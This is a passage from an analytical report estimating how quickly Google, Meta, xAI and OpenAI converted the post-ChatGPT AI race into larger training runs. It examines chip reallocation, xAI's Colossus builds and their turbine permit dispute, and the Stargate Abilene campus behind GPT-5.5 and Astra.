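| Run under way, by 12 March 2024 | at least 4 |

The total lag is the first figure, 19 to 28 months, a range that includes the 24 months estimated for GPT-4. It depends on the year Patel suggested and assumes that the chips in the RoCE cluster came from that order, which Zuckerberg implied but did not state.

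### Whether these runs belong to the race

Zuckerberg's account and the age of Google's TPUs suggest that neither company bought its chips to compete with ChatGPT, but both used them differently because of it. A model that exists only because a company moved chips from another use can still be a result of the AI race. The size of the race's effect depends on how much smaller or later Gemini Ultra and Llama 3 405B would have been if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

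Hassabis's remark about compute is the evidence that the size of Google's run changed. If DeepMind and Brain would otherwise each have trained a large model on half of the available chips, merging them doubled the largest run without any new chips. At the old growth rate of about fivefold a year, frontier training compute doubles in roughly five months, so the merger would have brought Google's largest model forward by about five months. The even split is an assumption, and Google might have merged the laboratories later anyway to pool their chips. Both laboratories were also building large language models before ChatGPT, so a big Google model in 2024 was likely even without the race.

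A comparison with Llama 2 shows how much the size of Meta's training runs depended on its priorities. Llama 2 70B took 1.72 million chip-hours on A100s. By 2022 Meta had described a research cluster designed for 16,000 of these chips, which could do that work in four and a half days, or in 18 days using a quarter of the chips. Meta could have trained a much larger Llama 2 on hardware it had or was about to have, but it did not, partly because it lacked experience with large training jobs. According to Meta's 2025 history, a typical training job in 2022 ran on 128 GPUs, and engineers had to learn within weeks to run jobs on 2,000 and then 4,000.

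But that history is also evidence against a large race effect. It attributes Meta's move to very large training jobs to language models and dates it to 2022, but doesn't say whether the move came before or after ChatGPT's release at the end of November. Zuckerberg, too, expected large models to matter before he knew which kind. Without ChatGPT, Meta would probably have trained a Llama 3 of some size. It seems less likely that Meta would have put 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP into it by mid-2024, because Zuckerberg said the shock of ChatGPT and the image generators led to the new group and its aim of building leading models.

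The dates fit the Reels story, but they would fit equally well if Meta ordered the chips in January 2023 as a direct reaction to ChatGPT. With a wait of eight to eleven months, the chips would have arrived between September and December, in time for the clusters that Meta completed in late 2023. In that case, the hardware itself would be a race effect, with a total lag of 18 months. The case for the Reels story rests on Zuckerberg's word and on his not objecting to Patel's date. Meta could clarify the matter by publishing its orders.

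The training run for Llama 3 405B used 16,384 H100s, less than 5% of the 350,000 that Meta planned to have by the end of 2024. Meta could plausibly have used chips bought for Reels for this run and ordered most of the others after ChatGPT's release. In that case, the later orders would be the stronger evidence of a race, but they would have affected only models after Llama 3.

### Why reallocation can't last

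Gemini and Llama 3 weaken the argument that a race effect would not show up in charts of training compute for about two years. By moving existing chips, Google could respond in 12 to 14 months and Meta in 20, so part of the effect could have appeared in data from late 2023 and 2024. The size of this early effect was limited by how many chips each company could spare from those it already had or would soon receive.

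Moving chips to the biggest run also gives only a one-time increase in its compute. Suppose a company normally enlarges its biggest run fivefold a year, and in one year it also doubles the share of its chips that go to that run. The run grows tenfold. The next year, with the share unchanged, it grows fivefold again. A chart would show one or two models above the old line and then growth at the old rate, which is not a trend break. To keep the run growing faster than fivefold a year, the company would have to keep raising the share, which it can do only until it has no more chips to move.

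Llama 3 looks even less like a trend break when measured against the frontier. Meta trained it with almost 50 times as much compute as Llama 2, released a year earlier. That increase is about two and a half years' growth at the old frontier rate, but Llama 2 was far from the frontier, so Meta could grow much faster than that rate by catching up, without advancing the frontier. Meta described Llama 3 405B as comparable in quality to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 16 months earlier.

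Meta then did the same with buildings. Each cluster of 24,576 chips used all the power a single building could supply, and the researchers wanted about ten times more. Meta usually puts five or more identical buildings on one site, so it emptied five that were in use and turned them into a single cluster of 129,000 H100s within months. The work was expensive. *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2025) quotes Yee Jiun Song, a Meta vice-president, on having to shut down data centers that were serving users without the users noticing, and on moving thousands of racks.

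Meta (2025) says its RoCE clusters grew from 4,000 to 24,000 to 129,000 GPUs in less than two years. That 32-fold increase overstates the growth, because Meta's InfiniBand research cluster already had 16,000 GPUs. Measured from there, the increase is eightfold, although the newer chips are also faster.

A company can empty its spare buildings or merge its laboratories only once. Meta plans for its next cluster, Prometheus, to draw one gigawatt, and is combining several of its ordinary data centers with rented space nearby and weatherproof tents to build it.

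## xAI's Colossus: a cluster built in four months

Google and Meta responded to ChatGPT partly with hardware they had bought for other purposes. Elon Musk's xAI had no such hardware, yet it built Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. This makes xAI the most plausible case of a company producing an early race effect by building quickly.

### From the founding to the Memphis site

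Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, a little over three months after ChatGPT's launch, and announced it publicly in July. The company can't have ordered chips before ChatGPT came out, so its spending is easier to interpret than Meta's order for Reels. But Musk had co-founded OpenAI and later fallen out with its leaders, so he might have set up a rival even without ChatGPT.

xAI began with rented chips. According to DataCenter Dynamics' *xAI drops plans for $10bn Oracle cloud expansion*, it rented around 16,000 Nvidia GPUs from Oracle, one of whose largest cloud customers it became. It released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023, a date that comes from SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the share prospectus of Musk's rocket company, which bought xAI in February 2026.

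xAI and Oracle then negotiated a $10 billion deal, under which xAI would rent the processors for a planned supercomputer over several years. On 10 July 2024, Reuters' *Musk's xAI, Oracle end talks on $10 billion server deal* (2024) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the talks had ended. Musk wanted the machine sooner than Oracle thought possible, and Oracle doubted that xAI's preferred site had enough power. Musk explained that xAI had to be faster than its rivals and that "we must have our own hands on the steering wheel", as McKay, in *Musk’s xAI Calls off $10 Billion Oracle Server Deal*, quotes him.

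The reported end of the talks with Oracle came too late to have prompted the build. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the first work to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared at a former Electrolux factory. That was 11 weeks before the report about Oracle and eight weeks before *Elon Musk selects Memphis for ‘world’s largest’ supercomputer site* (Morris, 2024) covered the choice of Memphis. Either xAI prepared its own site while still negotiating, or the talks had in effect failed by the spring.

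### What the 122 days cover

In a post reproduced by Fortune (2024), Musk wrote on 2 September 2024 that the 100,000-chip cluster had come online that weekend, 122 days after work started. That puts the start around 3 May, which fits well with the road work that Epoch AI found nine days earlier. Fortune also reported that xAI selected the site only in June, but work must have begun before then.

The chips arrived late in this period. Nvidia says that training began 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 25,000 working H100s on 11 August and all 100,000 three weeks later. Colossus then passed a Google site with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s to become the largest AI data center by computing capacity, and remained the largest until June 2025, according to Epoch AI's ranking.

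It is less clear how long the doubling to 200,000 chips took. Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!* repeats xAI's figure of 92 days, which would end in early December 2024 if the count began when the first phase finished. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster reached 200,000 chips on 17 February 2025, 168 days after the first phase. The 92-day figure fits that date only if xAI started counting in mid-November.

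### A factory, a supply of chips and power from trailers

xAI saved time on the building by not constructing one. The Electrolux factory already had a roof, walls and floor, so workers could start on cooling, cabling and power. SpaceX gives about two years as the industry benchmark for a 100-megawatt data center on empty land, and xAI says it was told to expect 24 months for Colossus. OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas is an example of the slower kind of build.

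No public record gives the date of xAI's chip orders, but waiting times in the market allow an estimate. UBS estimated a wait of eight to eleven months in late 2023, so chips that arrived in July and August 2024 would have had to be ordered between August and December 2023. At the three-to-four-month wait of early 2024, xAI could have ordered them between March and May. According to SpaceX's accounts, capital spending in its AI segment, which includes the social network X, rose from $463 million in 2023 to $5.6 billion in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the first 100,000 chips and their facilities cost $5.3 billion. xAI therefore paid for nearly all of the cluster in 2024, though it may have ordered the chips earlier and paid on delivery.

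Electricity would normally have caused the longest delay. Before a utility can serve a customer this large, it has to check whether its lines can carry the load and then build a substation, which lowers the voltage for the site. The factory's initial grid supply was 8 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive AI data center gets unlocked*. Epoch AI estimates that the computers in a cluster of 100,000 H100s need about 139 megawatts, so the initial supply could have run about 6,000 H100s.

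xAI made up the difference with generators that burn natural gas and arrive on trailers. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, dates the first ones at the site to June 2024. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies the region's power, approved 150 megawatts for Colossus that November, and a new substation began to deliver it around May 2025. By then xAI had also installed large Tesla batteries, which generate no electricity themselves but cover short outages and peaks in demand. Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* gives their output as 150 megawatts, and Cleanview gives 324.

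Without its own generators, xAI would have waited until about May 2025 to run most of the first 100,000 chips, eight months longer than it did. But the generators may not have supplied enough power at first. Tom's Hardware wrote that the November approval would let all 100,000 chips run at the same time, which suggests that they could not in September. If so, the 122 days ended when xAI had installed the chips, before it could run them all at once.

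### Grok 3, Grok 4 and the total lag

xAI built Colossus to train its third model, Grok 3. Musk announced in early January 2025 that pretraining was complete, with ten times the compute of Grok 2 by his account, and xAI released the model on 17 February. Post-training and testing after that point took about six weeks, against seven months for GPT-4, though xAI may have begun some of this work before pretraining ended.

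| Starting point | Months to 100,000 chips, September 2024 | Months to Grok 3's release, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch, 30 November 2022 | 21 | 27 |
| xAI incorporated, March 2023 | 18 | 23 |
| Chip orders, estimated as August 2023 to May 2024 | 4 to 13 | 9 to 18 |
| First work at the site, 24 April 2024 | 4 | 10 |

The total lag measures how fast a company can respond. For Grok 3 it was 10 to 18 months, counted from the chip orders or the first site work, whichever came earlier. The 122 days spent building the cluster leave out most of the wait for chips and nearly all of the training. The 23 months from xAI's founding include hiring researchers, raising money and learning to train models on rented chips, which an established company would not have to repeat.

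Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025, supports the low end of that range. xAI said it had used the 200,000-chip cluster for the model's reinforcement learning. Musk had announced the expansion to 200,000 chips on 2 September 2024, so the commitment was at least ten months old when Grok 4 came out, and older if he ordered the extra chips before announcing them.

Even with the fast build, Grok 3 came out in February 2025, 27 months after ChatGPT's launch and three months later than the model of the hypothetical company, which took 20 months from signature to release. xAI moved faster than that company after committing, but it committed later. If the commitment dates from the site work, the time from ChatGPT's launch to the commitment (*d*) was about 17 months and the total lag (*L*) was about 10 months. If xAI had already committed by ordering chips before then, *d* was shorter and *L*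 longer by the same amount.

It is also unclear how much xAI added to the industry's total compute. Nvidia could not meet demand in 2023, so some of the H100s that went to Memphis would otherwise have gone to other buyers. Putting them in one place could still raise the size of the largest training run, the quantity shown in charts of frontier training compute.

### Colossus 2

xAI used the same method again on a larger scale. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, date the start to 7 March 2025, when the company bought a warehouse in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) found land clearing beside the building a week earlier, on 28 February. It dates the first working cluster to about 19 October 2025, because by then the gas turbines looked connected and the cooling equipment matched the 110,000 chips that SpaceX later reported. These were Nvidia GB200s, each worth about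 two and a half H100s.

By Epoch AI's date, Colossus 2 took nearly eight months to go from land clearing to first operation. SpaceX gives 91 days, which fits that date only if the count began around 20 July, almost five months after work started. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) puts first operation in January 2026, which would make the total between ten and eleven months. Ontiveros and colleagues found that xAI had done in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15.

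Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites include the cost of the chips:

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents | Power for computers | Total cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 139 MW | $5.3 billion |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 278 MW | $10.5 billion |
| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | 276,000 | 340 MW | $12.9 billion |
| October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
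| April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| February 2027 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts and 1.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2026, because it expects no further expansion before February 2027. About 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI (2026), so the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 680 to 1,320 megawatts. Skidmore describes the site as a data center of more than 1.2 gigawatts but notes that it is unclear how much of the capacity Musk claims in the area is operating rather than merely installed.

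### The dispute over the turbines

The US Clean Air Act requires a permit for large sources of air pollution. The review and public comment can take years, and xAI ran many of its turbines without this permit.

In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents of Colossus 1, wrote to xAI that the company had installed and run at least 35 turbines there over the past year without air permits. The letter, quoted in International Business Times UK's *xAI's Colossus 2 AI Goes Gigawatt‑Scale* (2026), also gave formal notice of a lawsuit. That summer regulators in Tennessee allowed 15 turbines at the site, according to 24tv.ua's *Скандал вокруг дата центра Илона Маска*. By then the cluster had been online for most of a year.

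For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, across the state line from the data center. Epoch AI thinks the company may have done this to get faster approval. Mississippi let xAI run the turbines for up to 12 months without a permit, and both the state's regulators and xAI have argued in court that the turbines are exempt because they are "mobile" and will stay for less than a year. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule requiring air permits for turbines like these even when they are temporary or portable, but it was unclear how the agency would penalise violations.

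In March 2026 Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines, three weeks after the only public hearing. In April the civil rights organisation NAACP and the Southern Environmental Law Center sued to stop the temporary ones. xAI had acknowledged running 27 without permits, but in July Reuters counted 59 from the company's correspondence with regulators (*Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities*). Reuters calculated that their potential emissions were far above the threshold for a federal permit and would reach mostly Black communities that already have high estimated rates of lung disease.

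Later that month, reports emerged that the company had agreed to remove 69 turbines over the following year. Mississippi's regulators upheld the permit for the permanent turbines in November, and by 1 December 2026 TVA had connected Colossus 2 to the grid. That was 21 months after land clearing, close to the two years SpaceX gives as the benchmark for an ordinary data center. By Epoch AI's date, the temporary turbines let xAI start using the first cluster about 13 months before the grid connection and five months before Mississippi approved a permanent plant.

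### Whether other companies could do the same

Other companies can also buy old industrial buildings, and the building work seems to have been cheap. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* cites a draft of the prospectus that put the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. The figure must leave out the chips, since Epoch AI estimates the total cost of the first cluster at about $38 million per megawatt. It may also leave out rented equipment such as turbines, which would overstate the saving.

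Turbines are harder to get. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, xAI's main rental partner, has committed about 1,140 megawatts to the company, 67% of its order book, according to Cleanview. A second company that wanted that much temporary power at the same time would have had to find another supplier or wait longer. Reuters found scores of off-grid power plants for data centers in planning or under construction, and local authorities often approve them within weeks or months. The method is spreading, but a company that relies on it now risks a lawsuit and a federal rule that xAI did not face in 2024. SpaceX applied for a state air permit in November 2026 for its next large project, a Texas data center with 4.3 gigawatts of fuel cells, according to Reuters' *SpaceX to use Bloom fuel cells for Texas AI data center*. Texas requires most such projects to get the permit before construction starts.

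A company with money, chips on the way and a team that can train large models could probably repeat the first Colossus build in four to eight months. Several companies could not all do it at once, because they would compete for the same chips and turbines. Judging by the two Memphis sites, on-site power saves eight to 13 months but burdens the people who live nearby.

Renting a finished cluster is faster still, if one is available. Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would take over all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, and expected more than 300 megawatts of it within the month. It pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs through 2029. That is $15 billion a year, more than the $12.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates Colossus 1 cost to build, although the payments may also cover capacity at Colossus 2.

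## Stargate Abilene: a data center built on empty land

On 31 May 2024, five weeks after the first road work at xAI's factory in Memphis, crews were clearing land in Abilene, in west Texas. The site later became the first of Stargate, a $500 billion programme in which OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank plan to build data centers for OpenAI. The Abilene project had some grid power from the start but no buildings, whereas xAI had a building but had to find power. The first Abilene building began operating about 16 months after the land clearing, a year after xAI's Colossus came online.

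### Eight buildings, a few at a time

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a record last updated on 1 November 2026, tracks the site building by building. Each building adds 103 megawatts of power for computers and about 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

| Date | Buildings operating | H100-equivalents | Power for computers | Cost so far | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
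| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 127,000 | 103 MW | $3.9 billion | Estimate from images and a company announcement |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 255,000 | 206 MW | $7.8 billion | Estimate from a completion date in a state filing |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 509,000 | 412 MW | $15.6 billion | Estimate, one month after an Oracle post |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 764,000 | 618 MW | $23.4 billion | Oracle's statement to investors |
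| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | $31.2 billion | Estimate from the pace of earlier buildings |

Oracle began delivering the first chips, in racks of Nvidia's GB200 systems, to the site in June 2025. Building 1 had its chillers by the end of that month, but the interior work was not due to finish until September. On 30 September Crusoe, which built the campus, announced that the first phase, covering Buildings 1 and 2, was live. But an image from four days earlier showed trucks and construction equipment at Building 2 and many neatly parked cars beside Building 1. Epoch AI therefore counted only Building 1 as operating, and thinks three months were enough to install that building's 50,000 chips.

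The 10 September 2026 date is that of Oracle's call with investors, so Buildings 5 and 6 may have started earlier. Epoch AI also assumes that Oracle meant the chips were installed and ready to use when it called the buildings "delivered".

The last row is the weakest because it rests on a comparison between two buildings. In March 2026 Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had in September 2025. Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 had started in April 2026, seven months after the September image, and so added seven months for Building 8. It now dates the start of Building 3 to 23 May, which lengthens the gap to eight months and would move Building 8 to late November. On 25 November, Kern (2026) noted in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that Oracle had still not confirmed the last two buildings.

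Epoch AI has corrected its account of the site before. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the programme's US sites, put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 gigawatts, with four buildings running. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete from the outside in March. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI halved its figure to 0.3 gigawatts the next day.

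The old and new numbers are easy to confuse because they use different measures. Oracle's 200 megawatts is the power the computers draw, while Epoch AI's 0.3 gigawatts is its estimate for the whole facility, including cooling and lighting. The first survey's 0.6 gigawatts is about three times the 206 megawatts in the table. A factor of two comes from the mistake, and the rest comes from the change of measure.

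Epoch AI made the correction on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. OpenAI had at most two buildings in Abilene for training that model, with half the computing power the first survey implied.

### Who committed, and when

Lancium, a Texas company that prepares land and electricity supply for large data centers, developed the Abilene campus. Crusoe put up the buildings, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The companies' contract dates are less well documented than the construction.

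The oldest part is a 200-megawatt substation, which Epoch AI dates to 2022. Whoever had it built almost certainly ordered it before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and very probably didn't plan it for OpenAI's chips. Like the H100s Meta ordered for Reels, it was equipment that a later AI project could use.

Crusoe had committed to the project by May 2024, when crews were clearing ground for Buildings 1 and 2. Work on Buildings 3 and 4 would have started in about January 2025 if, as Epoch AI assumes, they took about as long as Building 1. Oracle must have ordered its chips some time before the first racks arrived in June 2025. It had probably agreed to use the buildings well before then, perhaps by the time the clearing began, because starting them without a tenant would have been risky for Crusoe.

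OpenAI's public commitment came last. *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) dates the announcement of Stargate to January 2025, when OpenAI promised to secure 10 gigawatts of US capacity by 2029. By then, work in Abilene had been under way for more than seven months. The lag to GPT-5.5 was about 15 months from the announcement, but at least 23 months from the start of construction.

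Oracle is also involved for a financial reason. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, relaying a report by The Information, reports that OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centers, with staff looking for sites that would have substantial power in 2026 and 2027. But lenders offered much better terms when a more creditworthy company such as Oracle signed the lease. OpenAI and Oracle then agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts together at several sites, and reportedly share the risk of cost overruns.

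At another Texas site, in Milam County, OpenAI wanted to build for itself and SoftBank wanted to own the project. In January 2026 they compromised: each invested $500 million in SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary that will build and operate the campus, and OpenAI controls the design. The deal came almost a year after the Stargate announcement, and a lag counted from the signing would leave out that year. Epoch AI dates the start of construction to the third quarter of 2025, before the companies announced their agreement, so the signing can also come later than the actual commitment.

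### Power for the first two buildings, then for the rest

The old substation, expanded in 2024, let Crusoe open the first buildings before the campus had its main power supply. Epoch AI considers the substation sufficient for Buildings 1 and 2. Epoch AI later estimated the two buildings' power demand at 0.3 gigawatts, including cooling, which exceeds the substation's 200-megawatt figure. Either the expansion added capacity beyond that figure or the site's gas plant already carried some of the load.

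Crusoe built the plant beside Building 2. In September 2025, five gas turbines were in place and five more were under construction, and by 24 March 2026 the plant looked complete. In April the site was running on its own gas power and grid electricity, some of it from local wind farms.

A second, one-gigawatt substation serves the full campus. It was unfinished when Building 1 opened, and looked nearly complete in mid-January 2026 and complete on 28 July. If Buildings 1 and 2 had depended on it, they would have started in 2026, four to ten months after Building 1 actually did. With the gas plant alone, Crusoe could have started them around March 2026, a delay of about six months. The substation from 2022 therefore saved perhaps half a year, assuming that Crusoe could not have finished the gas plant sooner. xAI saved a similar amount of time by renting turbines.

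### Where OpenAI trained GPT-5.5

Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* reported the release on 23 April 2026. Six days later OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 "was trained at our flagship Stargate site in Abilene, Texas". Outsiders disagree about whether "trained" here means pretraining, reinforcement learning or both.

The evidence for pretraining in Abilene comes from the chips and from statements by the companies involved. Nvidia wrote that it and OpenAI had brought up the first cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips, that the cluster had completed several large training runs, and that GPT-5.5 was the product of that infrastructure "running at full strength". Nvidia did not name Abilene, but the number of chips matches two buildings there. GPT-5.5 was also a new base model. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with Kantrowitz published shortly before the release, Brockman called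 it "a new pretrain" that drew on about two years of research, and said he had spent most of the past 18 months on the chips and software for such runs.

Building 1 was large enough for the job, with 127,000 H100-equivalents, more than the cluster on which xAI trained Grok 3. It could have trained Llama 3 405B in about nine days at the speed per chip that Meta reached, adjusted for the newer hardware. It was available for nearly seven months before the release, enough for three months of pretraining followed by reinforcement learning.

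Some outside analysts nevertheless think that OpenAI pretrained GPT-5.5 on older chips elsewhere and used Abilene only for reinforcement learning. Their argument starts from a remark Sam Altman made at an infrastructure conference. *GPT 6*, a web page that collects statements about OpenAI's models, quotes him as saying on 12 March 2026 that the company was "training right now on the first site in Abilene" what he hoped would be the best model in the world. If he meant GPT-5.5, which came out six weeks later, pretraining was very likely over by then and OpenAI was doing reinforcement learning. His remark would then be evidence only that reinforcement learning took place at Abilene.

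But Altman may have meant another model, in which case his remark does not apply to GPT-5.5. The page's compiler took him to mean GPT-6, and Astra did come out less than six months later.

New hardware can also delay a first large run. In September, Brockman told the newsletter Stratechery that preparing software for a new type of chip takes "many months, sometimes a year". He agreed with his interviewer's suggestion that Nvidia's latest systems had been hard to get running, which might have held up very large models. If the GB200s were still unreliable in the autumn of 2025, pretraining on proven H100s would have been the safer choice, and reinforcement learning could have followed in Abilene once the new chips worked.

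A later remark about Astra gives the same side less support than it appears to. According to ChatSlide's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived With GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which relies on Wikipedia's account of a press briefing, OpenAI's Aidan Clark said that Astra was the first model the company had pretrained on more than 100,000 chips. This rules out a run of that size for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 could still have been pretrained on the 50,000 chips of Building 1, or on slightly fewer than 100,000 across both buildings.

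At least part of GPT-5.5's training took place in Abilene, but the dates, the chips, and OpenAI's wording don't show whether all of it did. If all of it did, the model's training compute came entirely from the decision to build there. If OpenAI did the pretraining elsewhere, that share of the compute came from commitments to other data centers, probably older ones, and the 23 months from land clearing to release apply only to the final phase of training.

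### What is known about Astra's training run

The evidence for where Astra was trained, and on how many GPUs, is better. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that, according to OpenAI, the model came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas. Brockman confirmed the number in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, calling this "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". Asked whether Astra was a new pretrain, he declined to discuss internal details. Clark's second-hand remark is the clearest statement that it was. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "big bets" on pretraining but doesn't say where or when it took place.

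Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the same number less clearly. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6* quotes his post, in which he credited "~100K+ NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVLink72". He almost certainly meant 100,000 GPUs, or about 1,400 racks of 72 GPUs each. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that the post could also be read as 100,000 racks, or 7.2 million GPUs. That would be 18 times as many as the finished Abilene campus can hold.

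Two buildings hold about 100,000 chips, so the run could not have reached its full size before Building 2 opened, around 24 December 2025. If each building holds exactly 50,000, "more than 100,000" would require a third, and Epoch AI estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 opened only around 23 May 2026. That would have left 103 days for the run, post-training and safety tests. The run more plausibly started in the first two buildings, which would then hold slightly more than 100,000 chips.

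OpenAI has not published how long the run took. Infobae gives 90 to 120 days and a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, without naming a source for the duration. The cost offers no separate support, because it follows from the duration: 100,000 chips at $2.50 to $3.50 an hour for that many days come to between $540 million and just over $1 billion. If the duration were right, the hardware formula would give a rough size for the run:

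100,000 chips × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 30 to 50% utilization × 90 to 120 days ≈ 0.6 to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about 15 to 34 times the training compute of Llama 3 405B. OpenAI provided the chip count but not the duration, and a run half as long would halve the result.

OpenAI released Astra a little over eight months after Building 2 opened. A training run of three to four months would have left at least four months for delays, post-training and tests. OpenAI used some of that time for extra safety tests. Axios reported that the company had slowed the release to run them after finding that the model might be able to discover and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems.

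### The lags

The table shows months since the first clearing of land and since ChatGPT's launch, rounded to the nearest month. All building dates are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Event | Months from land clearing, 31 May 2024 | Months from ChatGPT's launch, 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | 0 | 18 |
| First chip racks, June 2025 | 12 to 13 | 30 to 31 |
| Building 1 operating, September 2025 | 16 | 34 |
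| Building 2 operating, December 2025 | 19 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 released, April 2026 | 23 | 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra released, September 2026 | 27 | 45 |
| All eight buildings operating, November 2026 | 29 | 47 |

Companies sign contracts before they clear land, so the time from land clearing is a minimum for the total lag. That minimum is 27 months for Astra, and 23 months for GPT-5.5 if OpenAI pretrained it in Abilene.

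Getting the buildings and chips ready took most of this time. The first chips in Abilene were ready for a large run after 16 months, and GPT-5.5 followed seven months later. xAI started work in Memphis at almost the same time and released Grok 3 fourteen months before GPT-5.5. OpenAI got a larger machine, but the effect of xAI's spending would appear more than a year earlier on a chart of release dates.

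The 18 months before the clearing are harder to explain. Part of that time went into finding money, land and a customer, and Crusoe or Oracle may have signed contracts well before the clearing began. As with Colossus, earlier contracts would lengthen the total lag but would not change the 45 months from ChatGPT's launch to Astra.

OpenAI would have wanted a larger computer after GPT-4 even without the race, and the substation was there before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would be. But a 1.2-gigawatt campus costing more than $30 billion is hard to imagine for the OpenAI of 2022, which relied on Microsoft for its supercomputers. ChatGPT brought in the customers and investors who made a project of that size possible. Of the models described so far, Astra is therefore the most likely to have had a training run whose scale depended on ChatGPT's success.

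### The expansion that OpenAI gave up

OpenAI had planned to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts. By April 2026 it had decided to put the additional capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft made an agreement with Crusoe for the neighbouring 900 megawatts. TechRadar's *Massive 1.5 million sq ft data center campus planned for West Texas* still described the lease to Microsoft as expected in October. The industry may lose little capacity, but an outside estimate that counted all 2.1 gigawatts as OpenAI's would have overstated the compute the company could train on. An expansion plan is weaker evidence of future compute than a signed lease, and far weaker than a building with chips installed.

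Huang also wrote in his post that 400,000 GPUs were "coming online next", without giving a place or a date. Abilene's eight buildings, at 50,000 chips each, would hold exactly 400,000, and Infobae estimates that this many GB200s would need about 1.2 gigawatts, the capacity of the whole campus. If he meant Abilene, outsiders could mistake the total for the increase. The total would include the chips that OpenAI had already used for Astra, so the increase would be 300,000.

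### Stargate's other sites

On 29 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts, with more than three added in the previous 90 days. Only 0.3 gigawatts were operating at that time, all in Abilene. Epoch AI's survey from that month lists six other US sites and gives the projected capacities and completion dates in this table.

| Site | Construction began | Planned capacity | H100-equivalents | Completion | Main power source |
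|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Q3 2025 | 2.0 GW | 4.2 million | Q4 2028 | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | Q3 2025 | 1.2 GW | 2.5 million | Q4 2028 | On-site, type unknown |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Q4 2025 | 2.2 GW | 4.6 million | Q4 2028 | On-site gas |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Q4 2025 | 1.4 GW | 2.9 million | Q4 2028 | Grid |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Q1 2026 | 1.3 GW | 2.6 million | Q4 2028 | Grid |
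| Lordstown, Ohio | Q4 2025 | under 0.3 GW | under 0.3 million | Unknown | Grid |

Lordstown is mainly a server factory, run by SoftBank and the manufacturer Foxconn. The other five sites are planned to take roughly 33 to 39 months from the start of construction to completion, compared with 29 for Abilene, though most are also larger.

OpenAI does not have to wait for a whole campus to be finished before training a model, as GPT-5.5 showed. The developer of the Shackelford County site promised its first building for late 2026, and filings give October 2026 for the first building in Milam County. On those dates the tenant receives the building but has not yet installed all the chips. In Abilene, about three months passed between the first racks and a fully working building, and the two models came out seven to eleven months after that. At that pace, the first models from the newer Texas sites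 would appear in late 2027 or early 2028.

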